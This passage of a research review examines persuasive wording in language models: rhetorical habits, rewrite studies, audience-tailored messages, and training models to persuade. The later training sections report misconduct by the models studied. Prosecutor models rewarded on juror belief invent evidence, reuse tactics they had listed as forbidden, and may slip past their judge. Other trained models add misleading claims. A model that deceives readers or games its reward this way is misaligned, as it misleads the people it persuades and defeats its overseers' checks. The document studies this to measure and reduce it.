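| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing | 34.3% | about 5% |

Reddit users relied more than the models did on negative emotion (by 10.3 percentage points) and on testimony from non-experts (by 7.8 points). Only the Reddit users made threats.

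The models' replies varied widely by topic. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6 percent overall. The models also differed. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeal 9.2 points more often than the average, and Qwen3 used positive emotion 11.1 points more often. The simulated user's style had much less effect.

The finding that models use persuasive techniques in nearly every reply depends heavily on what counts as a technique. One example of logical appeal in the labelling instructions was an explanation of how nicotine patches reduce cravings. By that standard, almost any answer that explains how something works uses logical appeal, and logical appeal was most common (82 percent) on questions from the forum for simple explanations. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a reply can contain a technique without being persuasive.

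The labels were also rough. The researchers counted a label as correct if either of two human annotators had used it, but precision was only 58.3 percent, so about four labels in ten probably matched neither annotator. The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because the judge scored 98.1 for accuracy on model replies and 73.3 on Reddit comments. The comparison also counts techniques per response, and the models' replies tended to be long, which makes the gap harder still to interpret. The differences between topics are more trustworthy, since the judge probably made similar mistakes on each topic.

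The instructions also told the models to "generate the next response AI would make", so they may partly have imitated a typical chatbot instead of answering as they normally would. A tester would do better to send only the question.

### Grammar and lists of three

A program can count narrower features without deciding whether an explanation is an attempt to persuade. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) used 66 such features, most of them grammatical. The researchers split thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, into consecutive passages of about 500 words. They gave six models the first passage of each text, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with what the person had written next.

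GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", 5.3 times as often as people did. It used nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. It also favoured certain words, such as "tapestry", which appeared in 23 percent of its passages, whatever the genre.

Few of these features are persuasive patterns, but the study compares base models with instruction-tuned ones, which most audits don't do. A base model has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model has had further training to answer requests. The study included both versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the tuned ones were closer to GPT-4o's dense style. A simple classifier could tell a base model's text from a person's about 75 percent of the time, and a tuned model's text well over 90 percent. Larger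 models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar shift in more recent essays. Those written by models contained half as many pronouns as those written by people, and a third more adjectives. The lower use of "I" and "my" fits the finding from Reddit that people offer personal testimony more often than models do.

*Saying More Than They Know* counts the rhetorical devices in 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human essays all predate ChatGPT. The table shows the average number of each device per essay.

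| | Experts | Other people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of three | 3.73 | 4.87 | 7.13 |
| Rhetorical questions | 5.55 | 5.11 | 2.28 |

The models' essays had slightly more sentences, but even per 100 sentences, the models wrote about 1.7 times as many lists of three as the experts (about 6.8 versus 4.0). The four models did not differ significantly on the study's three overall scores, although some contributed only about a dozen essays.

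These essays are weaker evidence about unprompted style than they look. The prompt told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, which could easily produce more qualified statements and fewer rhetorical questions. The expert essays came from magazines such as *The New Yorker*, where editors like a lively opening. A model labelled the devices, and nobody systematically checked its labels against human ones. Lists of three are easy to recognise, so the measured rate of those lists is probably roughly right.

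### The "not X but Y" figure

The pattern readers complain about most is the correction of something nobody said. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Epanorthosis is the classical name for going back to correct or strengthen one's own words. It has honest uses, such as telling patients that a clinic that has just moved is "not on Bridge Street but on Mill Street", which saves them a wasted trip.

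Boggia measured the figure in several genres with an index that divides a model's rate by the human rate for the same genre:

$$EI_g = D_g / H_g$$

An index of 1 means that models use the figure as often as people do. The models were three sizes of Claude, and none of the prompts mentioned the figure. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times, an index of 2.2. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words and people used it 8.2 times, an index of 0.2. In argumentative essays, journalism and encyclopedia articles, models and people used it at similar rates.

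Boggia calls the results suggestive, partly because the human speeches and essays are a century or more old and neither of the two large gaps would remain significant after correction for testing seven genres. The program that counts the figure is a bigger worry. Boggia checked a similar program by hand on Italian text and found that 82 percent of its detections were correct in model writing but only 17 percent in human writing, where "not" and "but" usually mark ordinary contrasts. If the English program's detections were correct at the same rates, and it missed the same share of true cases in both kinds of writing, the real index would be nearly five times the measured one. The excess in speeches would then be about elevenfold, and the shortfall in informal answers would almost disappear. This correction is crude, but it shows why a tester has to check labels separately for human and model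 text.

Larger studies also find that models overuse the figure. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin version in answers from five commercial models and found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as in human writing. They then checked whether the context of each use gave any reason to reject X, and whether rejecting it told the reader something new. For example, one model wrote that Messi's World Cup title was not because he finally won, although nobody had suggested that the title meant only that. Of 307 uses by models, 52.8 percent were correct but unneeded in this way, compared with a third of 33 human uses. Only 1.3 percent of the models' uses were wrong.

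*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that the related phrase "rather than" was seven times as frequent in natural language processing papers in 2026 as in 2019. When GPT-6-sol wrote new papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers, it used the phrase about 2 times per 1,000 words, against 0.11 in the originals. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used it only 0.08 times per 1,000 words. Models' habits can therefore change greatly within two years, and an audit of an old model may not apply to its successors.

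### Where the habits come from

Boggia suggests three causes for the figure. The web text that models learn from contains a lot of advertising copy, raters in preference training like confident phrasing, and a model that writes from left to right can't delete a clumsy first attempt. Boggia considers preference training the most important of the three and left-to-right writing the least, but did not test any of them. The prompt is another possible cause, since people also write speech-like prose when asked for a speech. Each cause would produce a different pattern of rates.

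| Explanation | What a tester should see |
|---|---|
| Training text | The base model already overuses the device |
| Preference training | The rate rises when raters' preferences enter the training |
| Register of the prompt | The rate follows the genre, whatever the writer's aim |
| Exploitation | Within one genre, the rate is higher when the aim is to persuade |

In the Llama comparison, the base models wrote much as people do, which suggests that training text doesn't fully explain the patterns, at least for grammar. But those models had 500 words of human prose to copy from. Training text may still supply the promotional style that later training favours.

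Instruction tuning usually combines several kinds of training, so a tester needs the versions saved between stages to tell which kind caused a difference between a base model and a tuned one. Peng and colleagues compared these versions for five families of open models. In all five, the Mandarin figure became more common after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. In the two families with a version from the next stage, training on preferred and rejected answers, it became more common again. But the open models' final rates were far below those of commercial models, and some were below the human rate.

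Zamaraeva and colleagues made a similar comparison for one of those families, Tülu 3, and found no increase in "rather than" after preference training. The two studies counted different phrases in different languages, and Tülu 3 used "rather than" so rarely that a small change would be hard to detect. Neither study can show what happened in the commercial models, because their developers do not release the intermediate versions.

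There is better evidence that raters and reward models favor these figures. In two sets of comparisons made by people, answers containing "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of being preferred, after adjustment for length. In comparisons made by models, the effect was smaller in one set and absent in another. Zamaraeva and colleagues also took sentences from real papers and replaced the "rather than" clause with another of the same length. Four reward models scored the original higher about 70 percent of the time. The replacements also changed the content, which may explain the higher scores.

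So later training probably creates much of the excess, and people's preferences probably contribute. Peng and colleagues propose testing this directly by editing the figure out of the preferred answers, retraining the same model several times and checking whether the model uses it less often. Nobody has yet reported doing this for a commercial model.

How often a model uses a pattern also depends on register. With no instruction to persuade, Boggia's three Claude models used the figure about 25 times as often in speeches as in informal answers. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) finds that people and ChatGPT differ in how they adapt their writing to register, and that prompting narrows some of these differences only marginally. A tester who compares a model's speeches with people's chat messages would mistake an effect of register for a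 habit of the model.

### Habit or exploitation

To tell habit from exploitation, a tester has to change the goal and keep the question the same. The second half of the *Spontaneous Persuasion* conversations comes close. With an instruction to persuade, the share of replies using logical appeal rose only from about 69 to 77 percent. Framing rose from about 34 to 53 percent, and questions or remarks that invite the user to reflect fell from about 21 to 4 percent.

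Most of the logical appeal therefore appeared even without the persuasive instructions, as one would expect of a habit. The changes in framing and reflection do depend on the instructions, and they make sense because a persuader has less reason to encourage second thoughts. But the persuasive instructions also told the model to act as an expert in simplifying complex information and to convince the user that its answer was correct, so the new role could account for some of the change. A cleaner test would use instructions that differed only in their aim, and would fix the facts so that the model could change only the wording.

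Lists of three and the "not X but Y" figure look even more like habits, although no study here has measured either with and without a persuasive goal in the same genre. *Saying More Than They Know* treats even spacing as a sign of habit, on the theory that skilled writers save rhetorical devices for where they are needed. The models spread their devices more evenly than the experts did, scoring 0.75 against 0.67 on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. But the models' essays also had more devices per sentence, and a text with more devices tends to have them in more of its passages, which raises its score even if they are placed at random. The test would be more convincing if it compared texts with equal numbers of devices.

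When asked simply to paraphrase a text, models tend to use less persuasive language than the original.

### Turning a habit down

If a model uses a rhetorical device out of habit, it should be able to do the task just as well without it. Boggia tried several ways to reduce models' use of "not X but Y" in Italian. Human essays in Italian use the construction about 12 times per 10,000 words, and human speeches about 14. The table gives the models' rates before and after.

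| Remedy | Texts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction to avoid it | Essays | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction to avoid it | Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| Keep the best of six drafts | All | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Have the model rewrite its draft | All | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning on plain examples | All | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| Training on preferred and rejected pairs | All | 60.3 | 68.9 |

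The instruction is the obvious first choice, because it takes no extra work and brought essays and speeches close to human rates. In promotional text, the rate fell from 32.3 to 16.8, but the difference was not statistically significant. Training on pairs taught the model to rank those pairs correctly but did not change its writing, perhaps because there were only 570 pairs.

Fine-tuning on plain examples removed useful corrections along with empty ones. Boggia trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose strength the user can adjust. At three-quarters strength, the figure appeared 12.3 times per 10,000 words in essays, almost exactly the human rate, but not at all in speeches. At one-quarter strength, its rate in promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0. With two prompts per genre, some of that could be chance, but anyone using such an adapter would need to set its strength separately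 for each kind of text.

Boggia measured only how often the figure appeared and did not formally check whether the remedies changed the meaning. A model can also replace a phrase it drops with a similar one. When GPT-6-sol revised its research papers, its use of "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94. A tester should therefore count all the similar phrases before and after the change.

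### Frequent devices need not persuade

Preference training doesn't record whether anybody changed their mind, so a rhetorical device can spread through a model's writing without ever having persuaded a reader. How often models use a device doesn't closely match the evidence on how well it persuades people. Models underuse rhetorical questions, which make a text slightly more persuasive on average, and overuse lists of three, for which there is no comparable evidence.

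LLM judges may reinforce such habits, because they also reward sentences that reject an alternative needlessly. When Peng and colleagues removed the rejected alternative from sentences that didn't need it, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still tended to prefer the originals, about as strongly as it did when the rejected alternative was useful.

Repetition adds a cost that a rater who reads one answer never sees. Zamaraeva and colleagues had noticed that "rather than" annoyed them in papers they were reviewing, so they tested the reaction with two annotators who did not know which text came from which year. One found 11.5 percent of the 2026 uses annoying and the other 8.3 percent, against 1.6 percent and none in 2019. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

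$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

This is 57 percent for a $p$ of 0.1 and eight uses, which is the 2026 average. Both annotators helped write the paper and expected the newer uses to annoy them, and an annoyed reader may still be persuaded. But a phrase that helps in a single answer could plausibly do harm by its eighth appearance.

### Confidence that outruns the evidence

A model's habit of overstating things can mislead people even if the model has no goal of persuading them, because readers normally take the strength of a statement as a sign of how good the evidence is. *Saying More Than They Know* contrasts the claim that some studies suggest sleep loss may impair one kind of memory with the claim that sleep loss "without question" destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. A reader who accepts the second claim may base other conclusions on it.

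The paper tries to measure this mismatch with a score it calls form-meaning divergence:

$$\delta = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_p}{\varepsilon_g + 1}$$

Here $\rho$ is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence, $\varepsilon_g$ the number of real qualifications, such as "probably" or "according to", and $\varepsilon_p$ the number of empty hedges, which are phrases that sound careful but don't specify what is uncertain, such as "it depends on how one defines causation". Models had an average score of 0.017 and experts 0.009. Real qualifications hardly affect the score, because the formula adds 1 to $\varepsilon_g$, which averaged only between 0.18 and 0.28 in the three groups. Most of the gap comes from empty hedges, which models used twice as often as people (0.114 per sentence against about 0.057).

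The models' essays used more real qualifications than the non-expert writers' essays did, though fewer than the experts'. They stood out for caution that gave the reader no information. General instructions to be honest may not fix this. Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed 256,000 answers from 2023 models, each written under a randomly chosen instruction. An instruction to be honest raised the odds of "not X but Y" by about a third compared with an instruction to be helpful, while an instruction to state a level of confidence did not raise them.

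The divergence score also doesn't take evidence into account, so a bold claim would get the same score whether it was true or false. To measure overstatement, a tester could give the model a source of known strength and check whether the model keeps the source's limits. If the clinic's leaflet says the vaccine is free for residents over 65, and the model's notice says it is "absolutely free", some patients will arrive on Saturday and find they have to pay.

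## Drawing persuasive wording out by instruction and training

Counting the persuasive devices in a model's ordinary answers shows its habits, but not what it could do if asked. The simplest test is to ask the model for three rewrites of one text, such as the flu clinic's notice: one more persuasive, one less persuasive and one plain paraphrase. The paraphrase is the control, since any rewrite changes some words and the tester needs to know how much the wording changes when the request doesn't mention persuasion.

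### One text, three rewrites

Pauli and colleagues ran this test on short English texts written to influence someone. Half came from news, including clickbait headlines and articles with propaganda techniques. The other half came from ChangeMyView, appeals to donate to charity, and American presidential debates. GPT-4, Llama 3 or Mixtral rewrote each text to be more or less persuasive at about the same length. The originals and rewrites make up the Persuasive-Pairs collection.

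Three annotators with humanities degrees judged each pair. They had to pick one text as marginally, moderately or heavily more persuasive, and could not call it a tie. Let $s_i$ be annotator $i$'s answer, from 1 to 3 if the original is more persuasive and from −1 to −3 if the rewrite is. The pair's score is the average

$$PS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

A score near zero can mean that the two texts are alike or that the annotators disagreed. Overall, the annotators agreed fairly well: Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several raters and graded answers, was 0.61. This slightly overstates their agreement, because the researchers discarded and redid batches in which annotators agreed too little or failed attention checks.

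The models removed persuasive language more reliably than they added it. When a model was told to write less persuasively, annotators usually picked the original as the more persuasive text. Their choices matched the instruction less often when the model was told to write more persuasively, and on ChangeMyView posts the two were unrelated. Pauli and colleagues suspect that jargon in those posts made the task harder. They had also selected posts that other users had upvoted, so the originals may have been hard to improve.

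To compare models on the same texts, the researchers trained a small language model to predict the annotators' scores. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the real scores, against 0.388 for a rule based only on the difference in length. Five models then rewrote 200 new texts. Only the smallest, Mistral 7B, was significantly worse than the rest at adding persuasive language, and Llama 3 removed the most when the task was to remove it.

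Plain paraphrases contained less persuasive language than the originals, whichever model wrote them. Annotators confirmed this for Llama 3, with an average score of 1.13, slightly more than "marginally". But this isn't good evidence that models write plainly by default. The originals were in the test because they contained clickbait, propaganda or something similar, so almost any rewording was likely to remove some persuasive language. The same models might well add persuasive language to a dull text like the clinic's notice.

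Changing the role was enough to reverse the drop. When Llama 3 paraphrased as a tabloid journalist, its typical paraphrase scored as more persuasive than the original. As a journalist for a scientific magazine, it used much less persuasive language. When it paraphrased as a right-wing politician, its paraphrases were more persuasive the more extreme the role was, and only the centre-right role made them less persuasive than the originals on average.

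These roles are better evidence than the direct requests of what Llama 3 already knew. Pauli and colleagues' instructions for building their pairs named techniques to use, such as emotional appeals, loaded language and exaggeration, so a model could succeed by following the list. The roles came without a list, so Llama 3 had to supply the style itself, though it may only have been imitating tabloids.

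Words typical of the more persuasive texts included "truly", "must", "shocking" and "absolutely", while those typical of the less persuasive ones included "might", "potentially" and "seems". So the models varied persuasiveness mostly through maximizers and hedges, and the annotators agreed that the result sounded persuasive. But in experiments on readers, intense language has shown no general advantage and hedging has made little difference.

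### Louder and quieter persuasion

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, asked models to hide persuasion as well as to strengthen it. They started from news paragraphs, diplomats' posts on X and ChangeMyView texts that earlier researchers had labelled as persuasive. Four models then wrote four versions of each text:

- a paraphrase that kept the same level of persuasion
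- a rewrite with subtler persuasion
- a rewrite with intensified persuasion
- an open-ended text based on a one-sentence summary of the original

The resulting collection, Persuaficial, has about 65,000 texts in six languages. Two annotators checked 400 of the English texts, and both accepted 88.2 percent as persuasive, faithful to the original's content and consistent with the instruction. Most of the others had only minor factual changes.

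Four models also served as detectors, which had to distinguish the persuasive texts from an equal number of human-written texts without persuasion. The table gives F1 scores for GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Persuasive texts | News | Diplomats' posts | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Paraphrases | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Subtle rewrites | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Intensified rewrites | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
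| Open-ended texts | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A detector that labels everything persuasive would score 0.67 on this test. None of the four detectors scored noticeably higher on the human texts from ChangeMyView, so the last column is little help in judging detection. Scores did drop sharply for subtle news rewrites, though. Assuming that the texts without persuasion stayed the same throughout, GPT-4.1 Mini detected fewer than half as many subtle rewrites as human originals. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on news fell only from 0.76 to 0.65. Paraphrases were no easier to detect than the originals, so the detectors weren't simply responding to signs that a model had written the text.

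Modzelewski and colleagues also measured 196 features of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation in the English texts. For each feature, they took the difference between every rewrite and its original, and divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

$$d = \bar{\Delta}/s_{\Delta}$$

This paired version of Cohen's d isn't comparable with the ordinary version that researchers use for attitude change.

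The largest differences were in vocabulary. Models used a wider range of content words, repeated themselves less, and used fewer function words such as "the" and "of". For GPT-4.1 Mini, the effect size (d) for range of content words was 0.82 in paraphrases, 0.82 in subtle rewrites, 1.18 in intensified rewrites and 1.41 in open-ended texts. Most of the gap was already present when the model only paraphrased, so it has more to do with how models write in general than with persuasion. Modzelewski and colleagues did not try to separate the two, which could be done by comparing a model's intensified rewrites with its own paraphrases.

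A few differences seem to depend on the instruction. Intensified rewrites contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "faster" and "best". Subtle rewrites contained more plain statements and more uses of "might". In open-ended texts, three of the four models relied heavily on commands. These models used strong words to make text more persuasive and hedges to make it less so, much as the older models in Persuasive-Pairs had.

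### Writing for a particular reader

Skilled persuaders adjust their messages to the reader. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Płudowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Patterns of Personalized Persuasion in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do the same for readers with different Big Five personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, openness to experience and conscientiousness). From earlier research, they predicted 15 links, each between a trait and one of 13 measures of vocabulary. For example, they expected messages to conscientious readers to contain more words about achievement.

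Nineteen models then argued about issues such as the death penalty with imaginary readers who were low, medium or high in one trait. Of the 11,400 requests, 9,171 produced responses that attempted the task, and a program counted the words in those responses. A link counted as present if the trait predicted the word count better than anything else in the request, such as the topic or the reader's gender. The best model showed at most 7 of the 15 links, and no link appeared in every model.

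Nine models used significantly more anxiety words for highly neurotic readers, by an average of 0.41 per 100 words. Five used more achievement words for conscientious readers, by 0.44. Two used fewer words such as "think" and "know" for open-minded readers, the opposite of what was expected. These averages include only models with a significant result, so they overstate how much a typical model adapts. A model might also mention anxiety more often just because the request mentioned neuroticism.

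The evidence on gender is more consistent. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 requests for personal messages and 150 for political arguments, each in two versions that differed only in the recipient's gender. Thirteen models responded to the requests, but GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of the political ones that the political comparison includes only the other ten. GPT-4o then compared the two texts in each pair on 19 categories of style, once in each order.

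Across the models, texts for women were more affectionate, polite and emotional, while texts for men were more direct and logical. When Llama 3.3 urged a brother to learn a language, it brought up careers and called the project a challenge, but its version for a sister was about quality time together. Human annotators noticed the same overall difference in Llama 3.3's texts. Replacing the gendered words in those texts hardly changed the scores GPT-4o gave them, so GPT-4o wasn't just reacting to words like "bro". The researchers had only GPT-5 mini write in 15 more languages, and found much the same stereotypes there.

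The same method can test how the sender's motive affects the wording. When the request included an insincere reason, some models wrote more emotional and playful messages, while others showed no significant change.

### Adaptation or stereotype

Neither study measured whether the changes in wording help. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which personal information made models more persuasive, but that doesn't mean that these particular changes do. An adaptation works if messages persuade their intended readers better than messages meant for somebody else. Let $Y_{wm}$ be the average effect on men of messages written for women, and define $Y_{ww}$, $Y_{mw}$ and $Y_{mm}$ in the same way, with the intended reader first. The benefit of matching is

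$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y_{ww} - Y_{mw}) + (Y_{mm} - Y_{wm})\right]$$

Suppose the texts written for men move everybody by 4 points and the texts written for women move everybody by 2. Then $A$ is zero, even though the model has changed its wording for the reader. The sender would persuade women more by giving them the men's version.

A tester should also request the same messages without asking for persuasion. If a model's ordinary notes to sisters are just as warm, the warmth reflects a stereotype about how to talk to women rather than a view of what persuades them. Llama 3.3's two messages also gave different reasons for learning a language, so any difference in their effect would not be due to presentation alone.

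### Learning from likes

Instructions can only draw on what a model has already learned, whereas training on audience response can add to it. PersuasionBench, a large public dataset for such training from *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, consists of matched pairs of more and less popular company tweets. The tweets in each pair were posted within 45 days of each other, and posting time explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in engagement.

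The paper coined "transsuasion" for the task of turning a less popular tweet into one that will do better, while keeping the sender, audience, time and meaning the same. In one example, a tweet about little-known layer shortcuts in Photoshop becomes a question about who says there are no shortcuts in real life. The new version is livelier, but it no longer mentions layers.

Many of the pairs fit this definition only loosely. More than half of the 1.57 million allow for images, and another 241,000 may highlight different parts of the same web page. Only about 430,000 compare text with text and involve no images. Even those can differ in their facts, because the researchers used a similarity score to match meaning.

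One of the benchmark's tests is to pick which of two tweets got more likes. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for companies that were not in the training data.

| Model | No examples | Five or ten examples | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 42.1 | 50.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.2 | 51.7 | – |
| GPT-4 | 52.2 | 55.1 | – |
| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 61.9 | – |

Vicuna was a small and fairly weak model even at the time, but training on about 3 million tweets put it 15 points ahead of GPT-4o. GPT-4o is now old, and newer models probably do better without training. Still, the result is consistent with the headline tests, where small models trained on clicks beat Claude Opus 5.5.

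The evidence that training improved Vicuna's own writing is weaker. The researchers ran a tournament between models and gave each an Elo rating, the system chess players use. A lead of $D$ points corresponds to a chance of winning of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

The trained Vicuna scored 1293 on average and GPT-4o scored 1251, which gives Vicuna a 56 percent chance of beating GPT-4o. The companies' own more popular tweets scored 1357. Vicuna had a 41 percent chance of beating them and GPT-4o had about a 36 percent chance, which the paper's abstract mistakenly gives as GPT-4o's chance of losing.

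Another copy of Vicuna, rather than human readers, judged this tournament. It was trained on the whole collection, including the test pairs. Many of the same tweets were used to train the contestant, so the two models probably made some of the same errors about what people like. Those shared errors could easily account for the trained contestant's small lead over GPT-4o.

According to the same judge, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved tweets that had done poorly but made popular tweets worse. The popular tweets, like the paraphrased clickbait, were already unusually good at getting attention. The trained models still slightly improved popular tweets. In checks, between 88 and 94 percent of the trained models' rewrites kept the facts.

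### Training on an audience's reactions

A model can also learn by trying to persuade an audience and receiving a reward when it succeeds. The audience is usually another model. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama this way. The Llama became better at persuading models it had not trained against, though it remained weaker than the leading models of the time.

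Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, measured what this kind of training does to accuracy. They used 1,221 criminal cases from London's Old Bailey, each with a fixed list of evidence, so that anyone could check whether a claim had support. A small Qwen3 model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a larger model that played a juror. After each turn, the juror gave a probability of conviction, $\mu$. The prosecutor's reward was

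$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's starting belief, $\mu_3$ the final one, and $r_f$ a small bonus for answering in the right format. Nothing in the reward depended on truth.

A sceptical juror started with a belief of 0.1, so the largest possible shift was 0.9. Training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The number of invented pieces of evidence also rose, from about one per case to more than six. Both prosecutors also invented more claims in two settings where they had not trained, a house sale and a nutrition consultation.

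This success may not carry over to people. The trained models began to use lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might work on a model juror that has to report a number but would probably puzzle a human one. The study also can't show that the models learned better wording, because they learned to add false content, which could have moved the model juror however they phrased it.

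Honest arguments could work too. Across 8,800 conversations, misrepresentation, pressure on the juror's beliefs and false information were among the tactics most strongly linked to conviction, but logical appeals were linked to it too. Wei and colleagues therefore tried to steer the training towards acceptable tactics. Definitions of good and bad tactics and examples of clean arguments each reduced the bad tactics at first, but the prosecutors quickly returned to bad tactics when the reward depended only on the juror. In some cases a model listed a tactic as forbidden in its written reasoning, then used it in its argument.

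Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each bad tactic worked better. Together with the definitions, this penalty cut bad tactics by about 55 percent. But the shift in belief grew by only about a quarter, compared with three quarters for the smaller prosecutor without a penalty. Starting from clean arguments by GPT-5.4-mini gave a better balance. The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion. A single model acted as the juror, identified the bad tactics and decided the penalties, so a prosecutor might also have learned to break the rules in ways that this model misses.

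El and Zou (2025) include a test on people in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 characters. The models learned to produce the texts that the audience preferred and to predict its comments. The table compares each trained model with its untrained version and gives the share of its texts that GPT-4o flagged as misleading.

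| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

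The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more regular than this, partly because it combines gains from one training run with harms from another. Training made about one more in every 300 of Llama's sales pitches misleading, for instance, which could be chance in a test of about 1,000 products. The increase was clearer in Qwen's social media posts, where the number of misleading posts rose from 17 before training to about 49 after. On the same task, Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate.

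People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated audience. They chose which description would make them more likely to buy, so we don't know whether they would have bought anything. Still, this is the best evidence here that training a model to please a simulated audience can help it please a real one. The training didn't prevent unsupported claims. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product details mentioned no such material.

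### Drawing out or teaching

When a model persuades better after training, it may have learned something new or only begun to use what it already knew. A tester can get some idea of which by increasing the help in steps, from a bare request to a few examples, then to increasing amounts of training data. If a few examples produce most of the gain, the knowledge was probably there already. If accuracy keeps rising with the amount of data, the model is probably learning something new.

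Training seems to have taught Vicuna to recognize the more popular tweet. Examples alone only raised its accuracy to chance. With training, its accuracy on tweets from unfamiliar companies reached 64.5 percent at the halfway point and 77.3 percent by the end. If training had only drawn out existing knowledge, most of the gain should have come earlier. GPT-4o gained four points from ten examples, so it may have had a little unused knowledge.

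El and Zou also tried a simpler method, closer to elicitation, in which each model wrote two drafts, a simulated audience chose one, and the model trained on the winner. Although the model learned only from its own writing, Llama's sales pitches then won 56.3 percent of the time. Llama could already write the better pitches but didn't do so reliably. A tester can check for this by having the model write many drafts before this training and letting readers pick the best. If those drafts do as well as the trained model's, the training has made the model produce its better drafts more often rather than expanded what it can write.

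Light training can draw out what a model already knows rather than teach it something new, but the amount of training isn't always a good guide to which has happened. Dalmiere and colleagues call their training lightweight because they used an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model, but the adapter was large and the model went through the persuasive arguments about ten times, which is enough to teach it a good deal.

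Training can also change how often a model tries to persuade without improving its skill at persuasion. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-7B on harmless persuasive text made it attempt unrequested persuasion more often on most kinds of topic, while steering its activations had little effect. A tester who measures only the average effect of a model's answers could mistake more frequent attempts for greater skill. Asking the model to persuade both before and after training, and comparing how well it does, would distinguish the two.

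None of these studies reports a control with scrambled labels, which would help to show what the model learned from training. The tester would train a second copy of the model on the same pairs of messages, but choose the "winner" of each pair at random. This copy would learn the style and subject matter of the messages but nothing about which ones persuaded people. If readers found both copies equally persuasive, the audience's reactions would have added nothing to the training.

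Even successful teaching may not change what a model writes. As training went on, Wei and colleagues' prosecutors got worse at recognising that claims they had invented were false, so some of these claims were probably mistakes rather than lies. The researchers therefore also trained them to spot false claims. The prosecutors became almost perfect at this but kept using about as many bad tactics as before.

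## Measuring what the wording does to readers

As Wei and colleagues' prosecutors became more persuasive they also invented more evidence, so nobody can tell how much their wording contributed. To measure a presentation effect, a tester has to change the wording and keep the facts the same. Let $Y(f, w)$ be readers' average response to a message with facts $f$ and wording $w$. The presentation effect of moving from wording $w_0$ to wording $w_1$ is

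$$Y(f, w_1) - Y(f, w_0)$$

Comparing a model's message with a person's, or a trained model's with an untrained one's, usually changes $f$ and $w$ together.

### Designing the test

A test of rhetorical questions in flu clinic notices could go as follows.

1. Collect plain notices from many clinics, say 25.
2. Have a model rewrite each notice with a rhetorical question, and also paraphrase it without one.
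3. List the facts in each original and have somebody who doesn't know the purpose of the test check both versions against the list.
4. Bring the two versions to within a few words of the same length.
5. Assign readers to versions at random, and never show anyone two versions of the same notice.
6. Measure what readers then think or do, such as whether they come to the clinic.

The test needs many notices because a rhetorical device can help one notice and hurt another. Suppose the effect of a rhetorical question varies between notices with a standard deviation of 2 points. A test on one notice will typically miss the average effect by about 2 points, however many people read it. With 25 notices, that error falls to $2/\sqrt{25}$, or 0.4 points.

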